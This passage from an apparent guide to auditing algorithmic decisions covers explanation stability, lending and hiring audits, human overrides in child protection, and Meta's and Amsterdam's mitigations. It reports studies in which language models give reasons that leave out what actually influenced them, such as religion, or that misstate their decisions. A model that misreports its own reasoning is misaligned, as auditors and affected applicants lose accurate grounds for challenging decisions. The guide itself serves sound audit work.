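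**She can check that the explanation is stable** by generating it twice for the same application, then again after raising the income from 32 to 32.1. In the original loan formula, this raise changes the attribution to income from −0.4 to −0.395. If the main reason switches from income to the missed payment, the notice is close to arbitrary. Some jumps are legitimate. In the version with an extra penalty for incomes below 35, moving from 34.9 to 35 changes what counts against the applicant. Stability also doesn't prove that an explanation is true, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

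Bordt and colleagues object that testing explanations is largely redundant, because anyone with enough access to check an explanation could test the decisions directly and would learn more. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give a model's owner this much discretion, the only solution is to forbid black-box models for the purpose and use models people can read.

They are right that an auditor looking for discrimination should start from the decisions. But the notice also affects what applicants do. An applicant who wrongly believes that an income of 34 would be enough may spend a year reaching it and be refused again. An auditor who tested only the decisions would miss this error. Requiring readable models would prevent many such errors, though it might reduce accuracy, and it would not make the models fair. A one-line formula that ranks patients by predicted cost would have the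 same flaw as the hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

### Different reasons for the same application

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, compared the reasons that language models gave for refusing mortgages. They took 8,373 real applications that US lenders had refused, from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each with the same applicant finances, but set in a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. Four small open models then approved or refused each version and chose from the nine standard reason codes.

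Three of the models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral-7B, treated the two versions almost equally, so an audit of approval rates alone would probably have cleared it. However, when it refused both versions of a New York application, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-neighbourhood version and 2.56 for the White-neighbourhood version. It cited "other" for 51.3% of these Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood ones.

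Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although it had received no information about credit. Three models cited collateral more often, although the loan was the same share of the property's value in both versions.

Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. The researchers ran 60 comparisons for each instruction, one for every combination of model, state and group. Without any instruction about bias, the models gave "other" as a reason significantly more often for the minority version in 20 comparisons. When the researchers told the models to comply with fair lending law, the number rose to 35. Applicants who are given "other" as a reason have no specific claim to dispute, such as one about their debts.

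These gaps may be a different size at real lenders. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. They also had no credit scores, which may have led them to rely more on the neighbourhood, and the researchers used a prompt format that most of the models were not trained on. The test needs only paired applications and a count of the reasons, so an auditor can repeat it on whatever model a lender uses.

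### Language models' accounts of their own decisions

A language model can also explain its decisions in fluent prose, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call such an account faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for influences that models leave out. They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loan and university admission decisions:

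1. A separate language model read a few applications and suggested characteristics that might affect the decision.
2. It wrote two versions of each application, one with more of the characteristic and one with less.
3. The tested model decided on both versions and gave its reasoning.
4. Where the decision changed, another model checked whether the reasoning had cited the characteristic as a justification.

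The researchers reported an influence as hidden if its effect was statistically significant and the model's reasoning mentioned it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. They found such influences in every model they tested, with effects of 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, changed its decision on a loan application when one sentence about the applicant's religion was added. It described his debts as too great a concern in one version and found that his creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

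The procedure makes mistakes. The model that checked the reasoning agreed with human judges 84% of the time, and some rewritten applications may have differed in more than the intended characteristic. But when Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain applicants, the procedure detected 85% of the planted biases. They treat each result as a lead for an auditor to follow up, not as a finding of discrimination.

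Models vary widely in how often they acknowledge what influenced their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a particular answer, such as a professor's opinion. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers.

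This gap matters because an outsider may see only the final answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave users of its reasoning models a summary of the reasoning instead of the full text, and some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. An auditor should ask the deployer for the fullest version of the reasoning available.

An auditor should be careful with faithfulness percentages. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports overall rates of 70%, 74% and 83% for the same 10,276 cases, scored in three ways. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under another. The methods differed mainly in whether a passing mention of the hint was enough to count as faithful.

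There is also good evidence in the models' favour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. The observer, another language model, saw one case and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of errors that the explanation removed:

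gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it took active measures by steering into the men.

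*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped people too, though how much depended on the test cases. They also made people more confident, which is a drawback when an explanation is misleading.

These results are compatible with the hidden influences. An explanation that correctly reports how a model weighs income and debt will improve most predictions, even if it omits an effect of religion that changes one decision in thirty. A discrimination audit is meant to catch that omission. Auditors can use stated reasoning to decide where to look, but if the reasoning doesn't mention a characteristic, that is not evidence that the characteristic had no effect.

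Models have done worse when asked for counterfactuals. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models what would have changed their predictions, then gave them the altered cases in a new session. The suggested changes nearly always worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked to make a cheaper house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36% in predictions of whether someone earned over $50,000.

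In the loan example, this would be like telling the applicant that he needs an income of 90, which is true but useless, or 34, which is false. Newer models may do better. An auditor can find out with little effort by taking a sample of real applications, making the changes that the deployer's model recommended, and running them through the model again.

### Rights to an explanation

The law can supply the criterion for these tests. The three sets of rules below differ in which decisions they cover and what they require.

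| Source | Decisions covered | What the person can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Which personal data the decision used, and how |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, if they significantly affect someone who considers the effect harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
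| US credit law (Regulation B) | Refusals of credit and some other adverse decisions | The specific, principal reasons |

In the leading European case, C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the ruling requires a company to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand and challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

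Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Vienna court that referred the case had thought the customer should receive at least the data and the mathematical formula, according to the Swiss banking law site cdbf.ch. That might be all an applicant needs for the invented loan formula, but few people could use the formula of a commercial credit score.

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The words "actually applied" also matter to an auditor, because an explanation from a simplified copy of the model, like the one that accounted for 21.5 of 38 points in Barach's example, arguably does not describe what the company applied.

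Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system's output, such as a recruiter's choice of whom to interview. The deployer must give the explanation, so an employer needs enough information from its vendor to do so. The article requires "clear and meaningful explanations", but does not specify a method or require the deployer to state what would have reversed the decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

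In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its reasons or tell the applicant that he can ask for them. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Regulation B requires specific reasons, so citing the lender's internal standards is not enough. They think that listing "other" without an explanation comes close to breaking this rule. The regulation's official commentary allows several methods of selecting the reasons. For example, a lender may compare the applicant with all applicants or only with those who narrowly passed. In the loan example, this choice of baseline determined whether the missed payment appeared in the explanation. An auditor should therefore check that the lender uses the same method for everyone.

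US federal law gives job applicants no comparable general right. An employer that rejects someone because of a background report must name the agency that supplied it, but does not have to explain how it used the report.

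## Auditing the people and procedures around the model

An accurate explanation of a score does not explain the decision if a recruiter or caseworker can ignore the score. To learn what staff do with the score, an auditor has to follow cases through the organisation, from when someone's details arrive to the end of any appeal.

### Mapping the process

A good way to start is to pick a few closed cases and ask everyone who handled them to show what they did, on the screens they used. The auditor can then read the written procedure and note where it differs. For each stage, she should collect:

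| Stage | What to collect |
|---|---|
| Intake | Who enters the data, what they can change, and who never gets as far as applying |
| Scoring | Who sees the score, and whether they see it before forming their own view |
| Review | Minutes per case, reasons for overrides, and override rates in each direction and for each group |
| Supervision | Who must approve an override, what training staff receive, and which targets they work under |
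| Notice | What the person learns about the decision, and when |
| Appeal | Numbers, waiting times and results, and whether anyone fixes the cause of an error |

Kawakami et al. (2022) studied a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors, whom they asked to think aloud. The work was slow because only seven of the 32 calls they observed led a screener to use the score. But they learned things the logs would not have shown. For example, some screeners discounted a high score when they believed separated parents were repeatedly reporting each other. They also saw two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about one every six minutes.

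An override rate means little without the model's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing the two. In the benefits agency example, 70% of the flags were wrong. If caseworkers overturned only 5% of flags, at least 65% of all flags would be wrong but upheld.

The direction of overrides matters too. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for White ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. Incentives can also discourage overrides. If a caseworker has a daily quota and must justify every override in writing, agreeing with the model is the easiest way to meet the quota.

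### Seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers by searching TalentClue, a recruitment platform supplied by another company. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, reports an audit of this service by her organisation, Eticas. It covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The audit found gaps in the agency's knowledge at all seven stages:

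| Stage | What happens | What the agency lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends a job description | A procedure for checking it for discriminatory requirements |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes charge of the vacancy | A way to compare analysts' decisions |
| 3. Search terms | The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters | Any record of the keywords |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | The ranking logic, and any record of the filters |
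| 5. Results | TalentClue returns some of the profiles | Any record of who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst chooses candidates | Reasons for including or rejecting them |
| 7. Employer | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on the results |

TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The auditors also had no access to the vendor's ranking logic. They therefore could not tell whether a disparity came from the pool of candidates, the platform or the analysts.

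Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the shares of women and men who reached a shortlist differed by type of job:

| Type of job | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
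| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

Women were also matched with lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was widest at ages 46 to 55, where 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men reached a shortlist. Candidates aged 16 to 25 had the lowest shortlisting rate of any age group. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from every stage. The service may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

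Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the totals alone would have found the system fair. This is true, but auditing the totals is a poor substitute for auditing the tool. Employers made the final choices, and the agency did not systematically collect their decisions. Testing TalentClue itself would have required the profiles it left out.

The data have other serious limits. They don't cover qualifications, skills or experience, so the audit cannot show whether equally qualified men and women had the same chances. The same person can appear in many entries, but the significance tests treat each entry as separate, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Men's shortlisting rate is 11.89% overall but below 10% in every salary band, so many entries must be missing from the salary comparison.

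The paper says that 24% of records lack gender data, yet it counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which together make up nearly the whole dataset. The 24% may refer to candidates instead of entries. Only 285 entries belong to non-binary candidates, and about ten of these led to a shortlist. The paper also reports a group of 242 candidates from outside the EU and says that 0.077% of them were forwarded to employers. That would be less than one person, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

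The audit's funding restricted it to bias and fairness. It identified possible privacy and governance risks but did not assess them.

Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, while the overall rate halved from about 18% to 9%. If both sexes' rates had halved, the gap would have been about 3.3 points. Women's chances relative to men's therefore improved, though the data cannot show why.

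The agency can act on some findings without resolving these uncertainties. It can log search terms and filters, require analysts to give reasons, and make access to the vendor's test results a condition of the next contract.

### Overrides in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since 2016, scores reports of suspected child neglect from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), it estimates the probability of safety problems serious enough for a judge to order a child's removal from home within two years. Call screeners and their supervisors see the score, but the investigators who later visit the family do not. If the score for predicted risk of removal is 18 or more, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to.

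Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the county had followed the score automatically. They found that the gap between the shares of Black and White children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 when workers made the decisions with the tool's help. The county then told them that their data contained errors in how it identified individual children, and sent a corrected set. Two days later, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, published new results:

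| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, only scores that trigger the default | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The published comparison uses the third row. It's not quite like for like, because using the tool would have led to investigations of 58% of all children, more than the workers investigated. The last row comes from the same paper's counts of children at each risk level, and there the tool would lead to far fewer investigations. The gap is wider than the workers' in both cases, so the main finding does not depend on the choice of threshold.

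The finding on accuracy was less robust. In the original data the tool alone was more accurate than the workers (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the corrected data it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the analysis can show which is better.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan offered a different interpretation in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (July 2026). They object that the tool-only comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They instead compare decisions before and after its introduction, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points overall and by 6.0 points among the highest-risk reports,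 most of which fell under the default rule.

Cheng and colleagues credit workers' freedom to disagree with the score, while Rittenhouse and colleagues credit a default rule that limits this freedom. Both could be right. The rule may have made workers more consistent on the highest-risk reports, and their overrides may have prevented a larger disparity elsewhere.

The size of the before-and-after change is uncertain. It is 3.3 points in one study and 0.7 in the other, which covered fewer years and counted children instead of reports. In the longer study, the overall gap widened again in later years, though the reduction among high-risk reports lasted. Two of that study's three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county.

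Neither study can determine how large the gap should be, because children's needs may differ. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they measured by placement in foster care. They found that an unwarranted gap remained but had shrunk. But foster care placements, like the arrests in the COMPAS data, may themselves reflect biased decisions.

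An auditor should report both comparisons, because the one with past practice helps a county decide whether to keep the tool, while the tool-only comparison helps it decide whether it could safely remove the workers. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, defended the tool to the Associated Press by arguing that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information".

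### When reviewers correct a model and when they defer

A software fault in Allegheny provided an accidental test of human oversight. After the tool's launch, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions through December 2017.

Workers were good at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families whose scores should have been higher went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families, so the workers' suspicions were often right.

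Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. When a score wrongly triggered the default, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports under the default. At lower scores, there was no clear sign that they noticed overestimates. Missing an overestimate is the more worrying error for families because it can lead to an unnecessary investigation.

Several conditions may have helped the workers. They could hear the caller and look up the original records, and they had learned to do the job without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. By the time Kawakami et al. visited, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool. Screeners also rarely learned what happened to a family after their decision, so they had little chance to find out which of their overrides were right.

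Elsewhere, reviewers have often deferred to wrong advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes dermatologists who became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer, and flight crews who cross-checked less when automation was present. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that people are more likely to defer in this way when tasks are complex or time is short, and less likely to when they must answer for their decisions. People can also ignore a useful model after seeing it repeat a mistake.

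Well-designed assistance can help. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that randomly varied whether workers could see a risk score. Access to the score reduced harm to children and racial disparities, and workers spent more of their discussions on matters the score did not cover. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that only 4% of the children involved with the agency in the experiment were Black, so the result may not carry over to Allegheny.

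In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the requirements for a court to rule against someone who had not responded. An assistant that cited the relevant documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter. Unlike a bare score, a citation gives the reviewer something to check.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

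An auditor does not have to wait for a software fault. She can plant errors deliberately:

1. She takes closed files whose correct outcome is known, and removes identifying details.
2. She makes a second version of each file with a wrong score, too high in some and too low in others.
3. She assigns the versions to reviewers at random, so that nobody sees both versions of a file.
4. She compares the decisions on the two versions, and makes sure that none of them affects a real person.

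Suppose reviewers recommend investigating 30% of the files when the score is correct and 50% of the same files when it is falsely high. The wrong score then accounts for the 20-percentage-point difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 93 decisions with the correct score and 93 with the false one. She would need more if only a few reviewers made them, since one careless reviewer could account for much of the result.

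Comparing the two versions is better than counting how many planted errors reviewers catch, because a reviewer who rejects every high score would catch all the falsely high ones. The comparison also shows whether reviewers resist errors in one direction only, as they mostly did in Allegheny. If possible, some reviewers should record a judgement before they see the score, to show how often the score changes their minds.

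Naturally occurring errors may be too few to rely on. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested AI reviewers rather than people, all 120 drafts were correct, so the planned analysis was impossible.

The files should also reflect what reviewers normally see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. If the benefits agency sends only flagged claims for review, even perfect caseworkers won't find fraud the model missed.

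People tend to be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the auditor can mix test files with ordinary work and tell staff that the files will appear during the year without saying when. She should also get managers to agree beforehand not to use the results to discipline individuals. Otherwise, reviewers may start overriding the model just to look independent.

### Auditing a system together with its users

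People and algorithms also change each other over time, which a single test will miss. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) proposes auditing both at once. The auditor first observes what the algorithm gives people, then changes what they receive and measures how they respond.

They tried this on targeted advertising, using a browser extension that 244 paid participants in the United States kept installed for two weeks. In the first week, it recorded the advertisements each person received. In the second week, it randomly paired the participants and replaced each person's advertisements with their partner's.

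Average interest in the advertisements fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale, and participants' sense that the advertisements represented them fell from 4.10 to 2.77. Targeting therefore made a difference, though participants were only moderately interested even in advertisements aimed at them. But after a week of seeing their partner's advertisements, they rated them about 17% more interesting than they had before the swap. Lam and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent benefit of targeting comes from familiarity. This explanation is tentative because their main statistical model, which pooled both kinds of advertisement, found no significant change in interest between the weeks.

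An audit of the algorithm alone could have found that targeted advertisements were more popular, but not that people's tastes might adapt to whatever they were shown. Recruiters might adapt too, for example by gradually coming to see the applicants a tool prefers as the norm. It would be unethical to test this by giving real applicants random ratings, but an auditor could give recruiters old applications with different ratings and repeat the exercise after several months.

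### Affected people and appeals

Staff can describe how they treat a case, but they may not know what happens to the person afterwards. The Allegheny studies relied on workers and official records, not interviews with the families under investigation. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) point out that researchers often worked with affected communities on early audits of housing and employment discrimination, but later drifted away from this tradition.

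Affected people can contribute most before the auditor has fixed the scope. Benefit claimants might say that a six-week suspension worries them more than the investigation, which would give the auditor another outcome to measure. They can also check whether their records are accurate and say whether they understand the notices. Later, they can comment on draft findings. To keep the consultation from becoming a formality, the auditor should pay them and publish any suggestion she rejected, with her reasons.

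Appeals are another source of evidence, because each successful one can help the auditor trace an error to the stage where it began. In one Allegheny case, the score appeared to be high because the data included a father who was in prison and had no contact with the child. If an appeal reveals a mistake like this, the auditor should check whether staff corrected only that file or looked for others with the same problem. She should also ask whether the person who decides appeals sees the original score, since it could influence the second decision.

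The number of appeals is a poor measure of how often a system goes wrong. Suppose the benefits agency wrongly investigates 140 people, of whom 20 appeal and 15 win. Counting successful appeals gives a minimum of 15 errors and misses the other 125. Few appeals could mean that decisions are good, or that the notice is unreadable and the deadline short. Comparing the language, age and disability of people who appeal with those of everyone who received an adverse decision can help distinguish these possibilities.

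The main practical objections to involving people are cost, privacy and representativeness. The cost can be modest. Judging by their published rates, Lam and colleagues paid participants about $11,000 in total, though this excludes staff time and software development. Auditors with a smaller budget could interview ten people and spend the rest of the money checking what they say against the records.

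Privacy is harder to protect when the participants know each other. Kawakami et al. described their 13 interviewees only as a group and left the identifying codes off some sensitive quotations, so that managers could not tell who had said what. Lam et al. let participants delete any advertisement from their data. A quarter did, usually removing only a few.

The most serious objection is that the participants may not be representative. Of the 402 people who enrolled in the advertising study, 158 did not finish it, and everyone needed a computer with the Chrome browser. People with unstable housing or no internet access could not have taken part, and they are often the people a benefits auditor most needs to hear from. Recruiting through advice centres and offering interviews by phone would reach some of them. Even then, a panel of twelve claimants, like a set of donated records, can reveal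 a problem but not how common it is. If several of them say that letters arrive after the appeal deadline, the auditor should compare the posting dates and deadlines for a random sample of cases.

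## Checking that a mitigation works

If appeal letters do arrive too late, the benefits agency can post them earlier, and an auditor can confirm the improvement by comparing the same dates a few months later. Most mitigations are harder to check. The agency's main mitigation is the caseworkers' review. It clears 60% of wrong flags, but that doesn't prove caseworkers can tell wrong flags from correct ones.

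The auditor can test whether the review does better than chance by taking a random sample of flagged claims and having each one checked fully, whatever the caseworker decided. Suppose 70 of 100 flags turn out to be wrong and 30 correct, and the caseworkers cleared 42 of the wrong ones. If they also cleared 18 of the correct ones, they cleared 60% of both kinds, which is no better than clearing flags at random. If they cleared only 6 of the correct ones, or 20%, they were distinguishing wrong flags from correct ones to some extent. The *z*-test for two proportions gives about 3.7 in that case, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

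### Before and after

The same approach works for most mitigations:

1. Measure the risk before the change, and write down the formula, the groups and the period.
2. Fix the target, and any harm the change must not cause, before anyone sees new results.
3. Test on cases the auditee did not choose, such as a random draw from the decision log.
4. Look for side effects on other groups, on other measures and on whoever bears the cost.
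5. Repeat the measurement in live use.

An improvement after a mitigation doesn't prove that the mitigation caused it. Organisations often act after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. Where possible, the auditee should first apply the mitigation to a random half of cases, much as the Gujarat researchers did with polluting plants. Otherwise, the auditor can look for a similar office that changed nothing and compare the two.

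### Meta's system for housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, which owns Facebook, over how it delivered housing advertisements. Even when an advertiser chooses a neutral audience, Meta's software predicts which users are most likely to respond. The complaint alleged that these predictions relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. A court approved a settlement six days after the suit was filed. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

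Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. The system starts from impressions, meaning the number of times users see an advertisement. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the impressions, from any advertiser, that the target audience received in the past 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the impressions of this particular advertisement. The "variance" is half the sum of the gaps between them:

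variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, but 40% of the impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratios. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, using the method that lenders use.

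Meta holds an automatic auction each time it has a chance to show someone an advertisement. The highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Meta usually sets the bids itself, within the advertiser's budget. When the makeup of an advertisement's audience drifts from that of the users eligible to see it, the system raises or lowers the bid for particular users. It relies on a model trained to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance, and does not receive any individual's race or sex. Advertisers never see the adjustments.

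The settlement set targets for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consultancy, checked compliance every four months. These are the targets and the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

| Variance limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Reported | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Reported |
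|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they used totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, so the match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Meta also proposed Guidehouse for the job and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent.

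Besides repeating Meta's arithmetic, the reviewer built an artificial dataset to test Meta's sampling and its estimates of race. In that test, a stricter rule for assigning people to a racial group raised or lowered coverage by up to about two percentage points. The reviewer also recalculated the real figures as if every advertisement with doubtful data had failed. Coverage for race at the 10% limit fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target. The review is therefore good evidence that Meta calculated coverage correctly, but weak evidence that the underlying counts were right.

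Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. There appears to be no public account of what happened to the system afterwards. In December 2023, Meta promised in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) to post the reviewer's future reports on that page, but the page had no later entry in July 2026. A settlement that requires a mitigation should also specify who will measure the risk after oversight ends.

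### What improved, and who paid

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They took six advertisements unrelated to housing, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They ran each twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. Real housing advertisements would not have worked because Meta requires the label on those.

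Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, balanced them by race and sex, and gave the two copies separate audiences so they would not bid against each other. They ran three pairs for each combination of six advertisements and two characteristics, for a total of 36 pairs.

Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was mostly low even without the system. Outsiders cannot see the eligible ratios, so Imana and colleagues estimated them from the average audience of the advertisements that ran with the system on. This weakens the result, because those advertisements were likely to be close to their own average anyway. The test is convincing evidence that the system pulls very different advertisements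 towards the same mix of people, but less convincing evidence that this mix matches the eligible ratios.

The system also reduced the number of different people who saw an advertisement by an average of 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are largely the same effect, since reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 11%. The mitigation therefore disadvantaged both advertisers and the people who no longer saw the advertisement. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, fewer people in both groups saw it, which Imana and colleagues call "leveling down". This was avoidable, because an alternative they tested, which splits the advertiser's budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

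Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements in October 2023, without the settlement's binding targets. The researchers' hair product advertisement had an audience that was 60% to 65% Black with no label, 55% to 60% Black when labelled as a job or credit advertisement, and 43% to 44% Black when labelled as housing. This was a single advertisement shown to three audiences, but the result is a good reason to test a mitigation again wherever a company extends it.

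The targets also have gaps. Because they count impressions, a company could show an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman and achieve a variance of zero. They also count every advertisement equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% received 78.9% of the impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving out the advertisements that receive most of the impressions. Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta did this, but the reviewer's figures did not rule it out. They recommend counting people instead of impressions and setting separate targets for large and small advertisers.

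### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested its mitigation in live use and then acted on the result. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed further investigation, which its staff did by hand. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among them, and avoid bias. In the Dutch algorithm register, the city told residents that Smart Check used 15 data points, that an employee checked the applications it selected, and that the city would decide after a pilot whether the model was better for them.

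Most of what is known about the results comes from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, part of a 2025 investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them totals, which they had to take partly on trust. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures, although the results were similar.

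Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so the city measured fairness by comparing the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 13.7% of Dutch applicants and 17.7% of non-Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

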